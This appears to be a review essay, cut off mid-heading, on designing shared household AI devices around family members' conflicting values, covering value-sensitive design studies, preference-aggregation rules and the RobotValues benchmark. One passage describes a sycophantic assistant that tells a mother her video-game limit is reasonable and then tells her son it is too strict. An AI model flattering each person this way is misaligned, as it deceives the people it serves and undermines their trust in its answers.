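None of the households had thought of this benefit. When the researcher explained it, 8 of the 11 new owners and 7 of the 9 who had declined said it would have been a significant reason to buy. Some may have agreed out of politeness because the researcher clearly cared about the subject. Even so, people can't tell an interviewer that a device serves something they value if they don't know what it does. Interviewers will miss such values if they explain too little, though too much enthusiasm may create them.

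Tuomela and colleagues recommend designing the systems' interaction for a family instead of an individual. But the two companies that made the systems only supplied contacts and technical specifications and scheduled installations. The researchers report no change to either product.

The values people express also do not fully predict what a product will do in their home. In a real-life trial reported in *Impacts of home energy management systems on electricity consumption*, Tuomela, de Castro Tomé and colleagues found that these systems cut winter electricity use by up to 30%. Use fell even in homes that valued comfort above savings or sustainability, though the amount varied greatly between households. Even when a product saves energy, its manufacturer would still have to ask people about their values and whether anybody was cold, because a meter records only how much electricity the house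 used.

### Unfinished stories and role play

No family can yet describe life with a robot nanny, but designers can ask people to imagine it. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, wrote short stories about future technology that break off at a decision, and asked people to complete them. In one, two parents are returning to work and need a robot to look after their baby, Ariel, for an hour or two at the end of the day. They visit an online store, copy the specifications their friends chose, and begin to make changes, which the reader decides.

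Six volunteers did the exercise individually, some in interviews and some in writing, and a group tried it at a workshop. Interviews drew out people's reasons better, while the writers said more about what happened after the choice. Participants wanted the robot to be punctual and trustworthy, to follow the family's language and habits, and to encourage the child to interact with other people. They differed widely on how independent the robot should be and how much privacy they needed.

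In Liao and Muller's workshop, the group listed the features that the store should let customers choose. Liao and Muller did not ask the group to agree on one robot, because members might have found it difficult to reconcile their specifications. Listing options is a good way to collect values, but it avoids the problem that Ariel's parents would face. The store can offer a choice between robots that report every cry and robots that don't, but the couple will probably take home only one. The exercise was a small early test with a fictional robot, so there was no product to change.

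In *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2023) aim to get closer to a working product. Their framework, for chatbots and voice assistants in general, has three activities that use canvases and cards. In each activity, the company's team and a group of outside stakeholders work separately, then combine their results.

In the first activity, the outsiders write scenarios about what they want from the assistant, the team lists what the technology can do, and together they match the scenarios to the capabilities. In the second, the outsiders identify and rank the values in the matched scenarios while the team turns them into requirements. The whole group then applies dams and flows by discussion, without counting percentages. In the third, each side drafts conversations with the assistant, and both sides act them out together. Developers can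 build from the resulting transcript.

All members of a participating family would belong to the outside group, so the separate stage would let them speak without the company present. But Leila would still have to object in front of her father. Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not fully address value conflicts or differences in power between participants.

They had not yet tested the framework. They proposed holding a workshop with a real development team, then surveying target users, who would compare the resulting script with one by an independent designer who had not used the framework. The users would rate how well each script reflected the workshop's values and their own. For a household assistant, such a survey should report each member's rating as well as the average. If four members rate a script 5 out of 5 and the fifth rates it 1, its average is 4.2, higher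 than that of a script all five rate 4.

### Care, and the people who provide it

When somebody in the home needs care, a list of separate values can leave out the relationship between the carer and the person receiving care. Designers using care-centred VSD, which Aimee van Wynsberghe introduced in 2013, start from a practice such as lifting or feeding and examine how a robot would change it. The central values, drawn from the ethics of care, are attentiveness, responsibility, competence, and responsiveness to the person who needs help. A robot that lifts a frail man by itself could spare his daughter's back, but it could also take away a chance for her to notice that he has lost weight. A powered suit would help her lift him herself and keep her in the room. The framework is meant for designing and evaluating care robots, but it cannot by itself show how a family would respond to either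 machine.

Felber, Lipworth and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* that older people and their caregivers often have conflicting values. They argue for designing these technologies with VSD and responsible research and innovation, another approach that emphasises bringing users' values into the design process. They base their argument on existing literature and do not report a redesigned product.

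Culture and personal history can add to these conflicts. Berridge (2024), in *Cultural Contexts and Beyond*, draws on several studies of families' experiences with care technology and asks designers to consider past trauma and cultural conflict between generations. For example, a daughter may install a camera because she thinks a good child keeps watch, while her mother, who grew up under a government that watched its citizens, finds it unbearable. An interviewer who records only that both value safety would miss why the camera goes unused.

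### Why families are difficult to interview

After an interview, family members are often still at home with the people they have just described, whereas participants in a workplace study can go home. Interviewing family members separately helps, and Hong and colleagues did this with parents and children in Taiwan before bringing them together. But in a household of five, a private answer is hard to use without revealing its source. If Leila tells the team that her father should not see when she is in her room, and the prototype then hides this from him, he can guess who asked. Designers could avoid this by collecting private answers in many homes and using them to choose features for every home, so that no family can trace a feature to one of its members.

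The person who volunteers for the interview is also likely to be the pilot user. In case studies in *Smart Energy Management for Households*, home energy systems often had one main user, and a company that speaks to whoever answers its email will mostly hear from that person. Friedman and colleagues warn that differences in power can prevent people from taking part meaningfully, and want designers to make it as safe as possible for less powerful people to raise concerns. They add that a project's declared values can help justify including these people. For example, a company that has publicly committed to serving every resident has a reason to insist on speaking to a grandmother, even if her son says he can answer for her.

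#### Parents who speak for their children

Parents know a lot about their children, but they also have interests of their own. The study of phone apps for monitoring teenagers dealt with this partly through stories. Friedman and colleagues reprint one about Paul, a widower whose coworker tells him that any parent who doesn't use such an app is negligent. Paul secretly installs one on the phone of his 14-year-old son, Ben. He finds nothing wrong, but he learns a lot about Ben's best friend, Jon, and wonders whether he is spying on Jon too. When Ben finds out, he throws the phone away, and their relationship never quite recovers.

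The researchers wrote about 20 such scenarios before they interviewed anybody. In the study, participants first took the role of a parent who uses the app, then that of a parent whose child is friends with a user's child. The second role lets parents consider the app as someone who never chose it, though it doesn't capture the teenager's own view.

Where possible, designers should let young people speak for themselves. In another VSD project, homeless young people wrote their own stories about how a mobile phone could keep them safe. One would have used it to record police harassment. Another doubted that phones helped at all, because a person who reported a crime "might get beat up later for snitching." An adult speaking for them might have missed both points. Children who cannot write a story can draw one, but with toddlers, designers have to rely on observation. One toddler in the Finnish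 study turned a thermostat to maximum in a little-used room, and the parents did not notice for some time, but this does not show whether the child wanted the room warmer.

#### People who adapt, and norms that move

People often stop wanting what they have learned they cannot have. Ashley Smith got used to resetting the water heater before every shower, and a grandmother who has worn two jumpers indoors for years may sincerely say that the house is warm enough. A designer who only records her answer will treat the old arrangement as her preference. One remedy is to let people live with an alternative before asking them to judge it. The grandmother could control the living room temperature for two weeks and then decide which arrangement she prefers. The trial must last long enough for the novelty to wear off and not commit her to anything.

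The Finnish interviews suggest that people are also poor at predicting what they will value about a device. All 11 households that had just bought a system wanted feedback on their energy use, but only 2 of the 8 experienced households counted it as a benefit. All eight said that the temperature had become steadier, and this extra comfort had somewhat surprised them. The new and experienced owners were different households, and most of the experienced ones had first heard about the systems from people who were developing them, so time may not explain the whole difference. Researchers would have to follow the same households for several years to find out how much people's views change.

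Norms can change, and so can preferences. If a company interviewed parents only after tracking had become a mark of good parenting, as it has for Paul's colleague, it would find plenty of demand for tracking, but its own product would have helped create some of that demand. Friedman and colleagues recommend building flexibility into a system's underlying structure, since new values and tensions often emerge after release. For a household device, that also means asking members again what they value, perhaps a month after installation and whenever somebody moves in or a child starts secondary school.

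### Lists of values and the people who live by them

Early VSD work recommended 12 human values for designers to consider, including welfare, ownership, autonomy and privacy. In 2009, Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected that a fixed classification can lead designers to find the values they already had in mind and overlook those that people actually hold. They wanted designers to start from people's own experience and do more empirical work before settling the concepts. Borning and Muller made a related criticism in 2012, although Borning had helped to found the VSD laboratory. As Liao and Muller summarise the criticism, the list was biased towards Western, liberal and civic values. Borning and Muller also suggested that researchers describe their own backgrounds so that readers can judge whose perspective shaped the results.

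Friedman, Borning and colleagues accept part of this. They say lists are incomplete at best, and people can misuse them to elevate some values over others that may matter just as much. But they think a list can help a team get started and give it a reason to discuss values in a company that isn't used to doing so. They therefore recommend using interviews, drawings and stories alongside a list.

The robot nanny exercise supports both sides. Participants raised accountability, trust and identity, which were on VSD's lists, but also family tradition and the child's social development, which were less obvious and more specific to childcare. Starting from experience doesn't guarantee new terms either. The study of 28 Finnish families includes "stimulation" among its values, and cites the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which has a category of the same name. The word therefore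 probably came from the researchers, though the families may well have valued stimulation.

Open-ended research takes time, and a company that sells a million thermostats cannot interview every family that buys one. It can study a few dozen varied households to learn which norms differ, then leave those settings for each family to decide. Leila's family could answer a few questions separately when they install the thermostat. Simulating the stakeholders with AI models, as the benchmark RobotValues does, would cost even less, but designers cannot learn from a simulation that a real grandmother finds her living room cold.

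### Which values should prevail?

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that VSD lacks an ethical theory for deciding which values should count and what to do when they conflict. A designer can learn from an interview that Leila's father values knowing who is at home, but not whether this is a good reason to track her. Designers need some further standard to distinguish a moral claim from a strong wish.

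Friedman and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how to balance competing values, and they list resolving value tensions among the areas where VSD most needs new methods. Their motto is "progress, not perfection". They compare human values with reliability and efficiency, which engineers are expected to pursue even though no system fully achieves them. This is a fair defence of using VSD despite its gaps, but a team cannot use it to decide what to do about Leila and her father.

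An ethical theory would probably not settle the matter at home either. Leila's father might appeal to the best consequences for the family and Leila to her rights, so a company that built one of these theories into its thermostat would be taking a side. It may be better for the company to commit openly to a few protections that no household can vote away, such as a ban on secret monitoring, and to explain why. Families who disagreed could then reject the product.

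Manders-Huits's criticism is hardest to answer when a VSD technique contains a ranking that nobody has defended. Dams and flows, for example, lets a strong objection override a strong wish. This protects Leila from a camera, but it could also deny her grandmother a fall detector she badly wants if one relative strongly objects to sensors in the house. A team that uses the technique takes a moral position on such cases and should be prepared to defend that position to the grandmother.

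## Can a rule combine the members' preferences fairly?

Under dams and flows, one strong objection can block a feature, so a family's objections may rule out every temperature for a living room that still has to be heated. An aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one decision, avoids this problem because it always gives an answer. Some rules rank the people and follow whoever ranks highest. Others combine everyone's wishes into a setting that may be nobody's first choice.

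### Rules that rank people

The simplest rule gives some people access to a device and keeps others out. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) reviewed products then on sale and found that the Nest thermostat gave each additional user either full access or none. They proposed granting access to individual capabilities instead, such as playing music or ordering goods. They then asked 425 Americans on Mechanical Turk to consider one of 22 capabilities each and decide whether six people should have it always, sometimes or never: a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour.

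Opinions about a single device varied greatly by function. On average across the six relationships, 32.5% of participants would never let the other person play music through a voice assistant, and 59.7% would never let them use it to order things online. Trust did not fully explain the answers. Participants were generally slightly stricter with babysitters than with visiting relatives, but 57% would never show a relative live video from the home's cameras, compared with 33% for a babysitter, who might need it to look after the child.

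He and colleagues derived defaults from these answers. Anybody at home may adjust the lights, young children may not use anything without supervision, and nobody may delete log files. The rule about logs is the most useful for a shared home because it also applies to the person who runs the system, so a husband who checks the front-door camera every hour could not erase the record of doing so.

However, every participant answered as the person who grants access, none as the babysitter or the teenager, and about a fifth lived alone. The scenarios were hypothetical, and 93.5% of answers gave the imagined spouse permanent access, usually because the participant trusted their spouse completely. These answers don't show what the thermostat should do when two people with full access want different temperatures.

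*KRATOS* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tries to settle conflicts between users' preferences by giving each user a priority number, with lower numbers winning. In the paper's version, both parents have 0, other adults 1, guests 2 and children 3, so a guest's thermostat setting beats that of a child who lives there. Suppose Alice accepts 60 to 70°F and Bob accepts 75 to 80°F. If Alice ranks higher, the system uses her range. If they rank equally, it proposes an average range of 67 to 75°F and adopts it only if both agree. If either refuses, a higher-ranking user or an administrator decides, but two parents who disagree have no higher-ranking user to turn to because both have priority 0.

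The researchers collected settings from 43 smart-home users in 14 groups and report that the system resolved every conflict. Resolving a conflict meant producing settings the apps could carry out, which a rule of always obeying the father would also do. They left a study of usability for later. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, tested an access-control prototype in people's homes for a month, but Sikder and colleagues point out that it did not handle conflicting demands.

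Averaging the ranges also rewards exaggeration. If Bob asks for 85 to 90°F, the system proposes 72.5 to 80°F, which covers the whole range he really wanted.

### Midpoint, mean and median

Suppose three adults share a living room. Ana wants 22°C, Ben 26°C and Carla 27°C. A thermostat could use the midpoint between the lowest and highest temperatures, the mean of all three, or the median, which is the middle one when they are in order.

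| Rule | Honest answers | Ana claims 16°C | Largest gap from anyone's ideal, if all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 24.5°C | 21.5°C | 2.5°C |
| Mean | 25°C | 23°C | 3°C |
| Median | 26°C | 26°C | 4°C |

Ana can gain by lying. She can get exactly 22°C by claiming 17°C under the midpoint or 13°C under the mean. If she claims 17°C, Carla can retaliate by claiming 32°C, which returns the midpoint to 24.5°C. If the thermostat accepts only answers between 16 and 30°C, both will end up at the limits, and the room will be 23°C because of the limits the maker chose.

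Ana cannot gain by lying under the median rule. Any answer up to 26°C leaves Ben's answer in the middle, and an answer above 26°C makes the room warmer, which is worse for her. Carla cannot gain either, because a lie could only make the room cooler, which is worse for her, and Ben already has what he wants. The argument requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal setting and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. As *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) recounts, Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median of such ideals is *strategy-proof*, meaning that nobody gains by lying, and that it beats any other option in a majority vote.

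*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies all the rules with this protection among those that ask each person only for their ideal setting, treat everyone's answer alike, and never choose a setting when everybody would prefer another. Each of these strategy-proof rules takes the median of people's answers, sometimes after adding fixed ballots that no person casts. There must be fewer of these added ballots than people.

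Fixed ballots give the designer a lot of power. If the thermostat adds two ballots for 24°C, the five ballots are 22, 24, 24, 26 and 27, and the room is set to 24°C. Ana is better off, and still nobody can gain by lying. But somebody has to choose the fixed ballots, and an energy company could just as easily add two for 20°C, which would lower the room to 22°C. For a couple, the one fixed ballot wins whenever it lies between their two ideals. A strategy-proof rule for two people is therefore little more than a default that they can override when both want to move it in the same direction.

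Without fixed ballots, the median is hard on a permanent minority. It ignores how far Ana is from the middle, so she gets 26°C every evening, as she would if she wanted 25°C or 10°C. A defense of the median is that it's best for the group, since the gaps between the setting and the three members' preferences total 5 degrees, compared with 6 under the mean and 6.5 under the midpoint. But Ana bears 4 of those 5 degrees, and she will probably still feel hot next winter, whereas a voter who loses an election may be in the majority on the next issue.

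### Choices that do not lie on a line

Some household preferences have more than one peak. A man may want music loud enough to dance to or no music, and dislike anything in between. Other choices have no natural order. Suppose a robot has time for one chore. Ana ranks cleaning first, then cooking, then laundry. Ben ranks cooking first, then laundry, then cleaning, and Carla ranks laundry first, then cleaning, then cooking. Two of the three prefer cleaning to cooking, two prefer cooking to laundry, and two prefer laundry to cleaning, so whichever chore the robot does, a majority would prefer a particular other one.

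Voting methods handle such cycles differently. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known methods pick three different winners. Social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn individual preferences into a decision, began in the 1950s with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow required that a rule work for any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how people rank those two. He proved that only a dictatorship, where one person's preferences always win, meets all these conditions. A related theorem, by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, implies that under every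 reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about their preferences.

Voting can still be useful despite these results. Theorists usually give up the requirement that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how members rank those two, and a family can accept a rule that someone could occasionally manipulate. But the outcome can then depend on how the options are listed. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant separately, its supporters may split 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Whoever writes the robot's menu of chores could split the vote in the same way by listing "cook pasta" and "cook rice" as separate options.

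### Bargaining from somebody's default

People at home can also negotiate, and the outcome depends partly on the *disagreement point*, which is what happens if they fail to agree. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) proposed a solution for two people. Each person scores every possible outcome, and their gain from an outcome is its score minus their score for the disagreement point. The solution is the outcome where the product of the two gains is largest.

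Take a couple with the same disagreement over a water heater as the Smiths. Dan wants 42°C and Ruth wants 50°C. Dan's score falls in a straight line from 1 at 42°C to 0 at 50°C, and Ruth's rises from 0 to 1, so at temperature *t* their scores are

Dan: (50 − *t*) / 8

Ruth: (*t* − 42) / 8.

If both of them score zero when they disagree, for instance because the heater stays off until they agree, Nash's rule chooses the temperature *t* that maximises (50 − *t*)(*t* − 42) / 64. This is 46°C, where each scores a half.

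Now suppose the heater stays at 42°C if they do not agree. Dan already has a score of 1, and any higher temperature would make him worse off than no deal, so he refuses and the heater stays at 42°C. The couple's tastes and the formula have not changed. The heater would also stay at any other fixed default between their ideals. At 44°C, for example, every change would hurt one of them.

A person who can more easily live without an agreement also does better. Suppose the heater stays off if there is no agreement, but Dan can then shower at his gym, which he scores at 0.5. The solution moves from 46°C to 44°C.

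Nash derived his rule from four conditions. The chosen outcome must leave no way to make one person better off without hurting the other, and people in identical positions must get equal results. The outcome must also stay the same if one person's scores change scale, or if options the rule did not choose are removed. None of these conditions restricts how the disagreement point came about. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes this point as the utility of the "status quo". In many smart homes, the status quo is whatever the pilot user set on the first day. An assistant could therefore apply Nash's formula perfectly and still only confirm the pilot's settings.

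A designer who wants a fairer bargain should therefore start with the default. If a coin toss decided between 42°C and 50°C whenever Dan and Ruth failed to agree, each would score a half on average, and the rule would again produce 46°C. Neither would gain an advantage from having installed the heater.

Even with a neutral default, more than one solution is reasonable. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) chose different conditions than Nash did and derived a rule that gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Suppose that disagreement again gives both zero, but Ruth is completely satisfied at 46°C or above. Nash's rule still picks 46°C, which gives Ruth a score of 1 and Dan a half. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule picks about 44.7°C, where both score two-thirds. Because both rules are reasonable, a company that ships one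 of them has taken a position on fairness.

### Taking turns, and who cares more

A household can also take turns choosing the temperature instead of agreeing on one. If Ana, Ben and Carla each choose every third evening, Ana's average gap from her ideal is 3 degrees, down from 4 with the median rule. Ben's rises from 0 to about 1.7, and Carla's from 1 to 2. Total discomfort is greater, but Ana gets what she wants a third of the time. Nobody has a reason to lie either, because the person whose turn it is sets the temperature.

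Taking turns treats people equally only if each evening is equally useful to them. Ana loses out if her turn falls on a night when she works late. No rota should let anyone chill a room with a sick baby in it. Taking turns also works badly for some decisions. If someone objects to any indoor footage existing, running the camera every other day does not resolve the objection.

Turn-taking also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose a cold room causes a grandmother hours of joint pain, while a warm one mildly annoys her grandson. A rule that adds up everybody's welfare would keep the room warm every evening, and so would one that protects whoever is worst off. But to apply either rule, somebody has to compare her pain with his annoyance on a common scale. Nash's rule avoids that comparison, but as a result it would treat a tenfold increase in her pain as a change of units.

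We cannot directly measure how much an outcome matters to one person compared with another. Scoring each person's best outcome as 1 and worst as 0 makes the grandson's annoyance count as much as the grandmother's pain. Asking people to rate their own feelings would again let them exaggerate. A household could instead give everyone a few "this really matters" tokens a month, so that using one on the heating means giving up a say over something else. That would discourage frivolous claims, but the grandmother might need a token every day. Her case is better treated as a need, with a minimum temperature that the others cannot bargain away.

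### When members care about each other's private choices

Majority rule has a weakness in matters that mainly concern one person. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) gives the examples of a person who wants pink walls when the majority prefers white, and a majority that cares whether a person sleeps on their back or their belly. Each person could decide such matters for themselves, but Sen proved that even a very weak version of this rule can conflict with the seemingly harmless Pareto principle, which says that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too.

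A home assistant can run into this conflict. Suppose Ana and Carla share a subscription to an AI health coach that can nag only one of them about sleep and diet. Ana dislikes being nagged and would prefer that neither of them used the coach. If one of them must use it, she would rather it be her, because she worries that Carla would take its advice to extremes. Carla would enjoy the coach, but she thinks Ana needs it more.

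- Ana's order: nobody, Ana, Carla.
- Carla's order: Ana, Carla, nobody.

Whether Ana has a coach is her own business, so her preference for "nobody" over "Ana" should stand. Carla has the same say over her own coaching, so her preference for "Carla" over "nobody" should stand too. Both women prefer "Ana" to "Carla", so "Ana" should rank above "Carla". These rankings form a cycle, so any choice the assistant makes violates one of the principles. Sen's own example was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* describes the same circular result.

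If each woman decides only for herself, Carla gets the coach, although both would have preferred Ana to have it. They could agree that Ana will accept the coach and Carla won't use it. But then somebody has to enforce the deal every time Ana wants to switch the nagging off, and an assistant that refused to let her would be unpleasant to live with.

*The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), a reply to Sen, argues that the paradox can be solved if social choice reflects how strongly each person feels, but concedes that this involves some comparison between people. A designer could also avoid the cycle by assuming that people have no preferences about each other's private lives. That assumption is least plausible in a family, where people care a great deal about what the others eat, when they sleep and whom they see.

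The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere with her at will, even if that person never uses it. On this account, a passenger user is unfree if her partner could lock her out of the heating at any time, however considerate the partner is. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Pettit's account is vulnerable to a version of Sen's paradox, so basing members' rights on freedom from other people's power does not avoid the conflict.

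For a home system, the most defensible response is probably to let rights limit what any rule can choose, and accept that everyone will sometimes like the result less than another option. The assistant would first set aside choices that belong to one person, such as whether it coaches her, and combine preferences only on what remains. This means ignoring Carla's wish that Ana had the coach, even if that wish is sincere and well informed. It also requires deciding which choices are private, which is often what the family is arguing about. A teenager may think the temperature of her bedroom is her own business, while her father thinks it is his because he pays for the heating.

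### Robots that learn from several people

The discussion so far has assumed that people state their preferences, but a robot may have to infer them from behaviour. With one person, researchers model this as an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to serve someone whose goals it does not fully know and learns about those goals by watching the person. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues extend the model to several people in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). They note that when people want different things, no robot can match all of their preferences perfectly. Each person can also gain by misleading the robot instead of simply teaching it what they want.

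They tested a common learning method that pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for a single goal that explains them. The robot ends up matching the average demonstration. A strategic person can therefore get the result she wants by multiplying her preferred value by the number of people, subtracting the values the others demonstrated, and demonstrating the result. For Ana that is 3 × 22 − 26 − 27 = 13, the same false value that worked when the rule took the mean. In simulations on a small grid, honesty was best when the two simulated people had compatible goals, but misleading the robot worked better when their goals clashed.

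People have less reason to lie if lying makes them worse off. In a follow-up, also in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) assume that a person also cares about her own experience of the demonstration. To convince the thermostat that she likes 13°C, Ana would have to sit in a room at 13°C. They prove that if people care enough about that experience, they will be honest under any rule. When three people vote on three options, giving the demonstration as much weight as the robot's later action reduces the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

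This is a good reason to learn from what people do in a room instead of what they enter in an app. But Ben and Carla would have to sit in the cold too. And if Ana can change the thermostat from her office, she can lie without sitting in the cold herself.

The July paper also considers a robot that hands control to one person at a time and sees only what that person chooses. Knowing only their favourites can mislead it. In an invented example, Ana values pizza at 0.50, soup at 0.45 and curry at 0.05, while Ben values curry at 0.50, soup at 0.45 and pizza at 0.05. A robot that watches each of them choose dinner sees only pizza and curry, which are each worth 0.55 to the pair, and never learns that soup is worth 0.90. To avoid this, Fickinger and colleagues have the robot refuse to carry out a choice the same person has made before, so that people gradually reveal the rest of their ranking.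 The method works mathematically, but a family might not keep a robot that refuses repeat requests.

Their analysis also assumes that each person's values add up to the same total, as in the dinner example. This assumption fixes how one person's strength of feeling compares with another's, so someone who cares intensely about every dinner gets no more weight than someone who hardly cares at all.

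In the follow-up, the researchers apply an extension of Gibbard's theorem to robots that learn from demonstrations. The rules that nobody can manipulate restrict the outcome to two options, let one person choose, or pick at random between rules of these kinds. The researchers consider these rules unacceptable. That may be right for a single important decision, but randomly choosing who picks dinner is close to taking turns, which many families already do.

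### Social choice and language models

Companies that train language models also have to combine conflicting preferences. When the people who compare a model's answers disagree, training merges their judgements anyway. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the merging rule deliberately. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers, an explicit voting rule combines the rankings, and the model learns from the result. In another, the system drafts many answers to a question, predicts how a representative set of people would rate them, and returns the winner.

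A household version of the second proposal could predict how each member would rate a plan for the evening, so the family would need to vote much less often. But the system would count its prediction of the grandmother's rating as her vote, and she might never learn that the prediction was wrong.

Conitzer and colleagues also discuss giving different groups different AI systems. Separate assistants would work well for reading lists or reminders. They would not resolve a conflict over a shared thermostat, because Ana's assistant and Carla's would then compete to set it.

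*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can serve people with different values. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the range of reasonable answers. A *steerably pluralistic* model adopts a particular perspective on request. A *distributionally pluralistic* model produces each answer as often as a given population would. The paper presents evidence that standard alignment training may reduce distributional pluralism.

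When a parent asks about bedtimes, an assistant can explain what different families do, and it can adopt a grandmother's outlook when it talks to her. Presenting a range doesn't help a heater, which has to pick one temperature. The proportional approach does work for a heater. A thermostat that reflected Ana, Ben and Carla equally would run at 22°C on a third of evenings, so the members would again be taking turns.

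More recent work examines the limits of combining preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes conditions under which alignment methods provably violate properties that a good aggregation rule should have. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) calls aggregation "necessary but incomplete", because a model trained on many people's views may still agree too readily with whoever is talking to it. At home, such a model might tell a mother that her limit on video games is reasonable, then tell her son an hour later that it is too strict. Neither paper addresses how three or four people should share one device, since the survey covers annotators' judgements and the other paper covers individual conversations.

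### What these rules assume about a family

Several problems that are hard to notice in a large population matter in a small group. One extra voter hardly affects the median of a city, but if a guest who likes 18°C joins Ana, Ben and Carla, the median falls halfway between 22 and 26°C, so the room cools by 2 degrees. Ana could lower the median to 22°C without a guest by registering two extra profiles that also ask for 22°C. So the median's protection against false answers doesn't extend to fake profiles. A maker that wants one vote per resident has to check who lives there, which means collecting more information about the home.

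Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives may need to speak for small children. Under a voting rule, a parent who speaks for a baby has two votes, and the other parent may object.

Most of the theory also assumes that people know what they want. Conitzer and colleagues cite research in which people became indecisive when their answers had moral implications, and a man who has to choose between his own comfort and his mother's may be indecisive too. A system could try to infer his "true" preference, but Conitzer and colleagues worry that such corrections could remove valuable information or serve as an excuse to discard inconvenient answers.

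A less obvious difficulty arises when members consider each other's preferences. If Ana raises her request to 25°C because she knows the others feel the cold, the mean rises from 25 to 26°C. The rule already included Ben's and Carla's preferences, so it now counts them twice.

Finally, answers to a thermostat are as hard to keep private as answers to an interviewer. In a couple, each partner can work out the other's answer from their own answer and the mean. A teenager who is afraid of her father may ask for the temperature he likes, and the thermostat will count it as her preference.

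## Do present AI models act on the priorities a household gives them?

A fair rule for combining preferences is of little use if the device does not follow the result. A thermostat will hold whatever temperature the rule produces, but a robot that plans its actions with a vision-language model (VLM) may receive its priorities as a sentence in its prompt. If Leila's family agrees that their robot should put privacy first, the model has to identify which possible next action protects privacy in each room, and choose it even if it would normally choose another.

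Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, tested whether ten vision-language models act on the priorities they are given. Their benchmark, RobotValues, contains 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 possible robot actions. In their opening example, water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor before somebody slips, or try to comfort her. Both are reasonable, so the correct choice depends on which value the robot has been told to put first.

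### How RobotValues builds its scenes

Collecting thousands of such moments in real homes would invade people's privacy and take a long time, so Han and colleagues generated them with a language model. Each scene starts from one respondent to a version of the World Values Survey that covers 64 countries. The researchers gave the model facts about this person, such as age, health, job and household size, along with a room and a time of day. The model wrote a situation in which a household robot must decide what to do next, and listed the people with a stake in the decision.

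A language model then proposed 17 actions for each scene, each meant to serve a different value taken from earlier research on robots. It also wrote a first-person reaction to each action from the viewpoint of every person involved, and stated whether that person would support it. A model used these reactions to name the value each action served, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence". These values were then sorted into ten broad norms, including safety, privacy, efficiency and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing).

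An image generator drew each scene from the robot's point of view. At each stage, another model answered yes-or-no questions about quality, such as whether the scene was realistic and whether a robot could carry out the action. In a pilot, this model had rated scenes on a five-point scale, but more than 85% of its ratings were 4 or higher, which made them nearly useless as a filter. One of the researchers then spent about 30 hours checking the remaining images and removing those with faults such as distorted bodies. Of the 16,000 planned scenes, 54.4% remained.

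To check the automatic filter, two of the researchers labelled about 100 samples from each stage by hand and compared their labels with the model's using F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected samples and equals 1 when there are none. The model scored 0.88 or higher on average for individual questions, but only 0.68 for the overall decision to accept a scenario, so some implausible situations probably remain in the benchmark.

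The household members and their reactions are simulated, which is a bigger weakness for a shared home. The researchers first tried to specify every member of each household, but the language model often invented relatives or changed their ages, so the researchers described one person and let the model fill in the others.

### What the models choose by default

In the first test, each model picked the action it considered most appropriate, without any instruction about values. It saw every scene five times, with the actions in a different order each time. To turn these choices into a ranking, Han and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by how often each beats the others. It gives every category of action a strength *w*, and the probability that the robot prefers category *i* to category *j* is

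*P*(*i* over *j*) = *wᵢ* / (*wᵢ* + *wⱼ*).

If safety has a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, the robot should prefer safety in three out of four contests between the two. One choice can settle several contests. If the robot chooses a safety action when it could have chosen a privacy action or an efficiency action, that counts as a win for safety over each. Contests between two actions of the same category do not count.

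An algorithm finds the strengths that best fit all the wins and losses. The published score for a category is the logarithm of its strength minus the average logarithm across all categories, so the average score is 0. If safety and privacy were the only categories in the example, they would score about 0.55 and −0.55.

Safety and accommodation consistently scored high, while privacy and the security of sensitive information scored low across several models. A family that never mentions privacy to its robot may therefore get one that usually puts other values first, even if nobody at the company chose this.

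A low score for privacy may not be a mistake by the model. If the privacy action was often the silliest choice in a scene, sensible people would have rejected it too. The Bradley-Terry method can handle categories of unequal size (27% of the actions served safety and only 8% served privacy), but it cannot correct for badly written options. Han and colleagues compare the models with one another and do not report what people would have chosen in the same scenes.

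### How people judge the same norms

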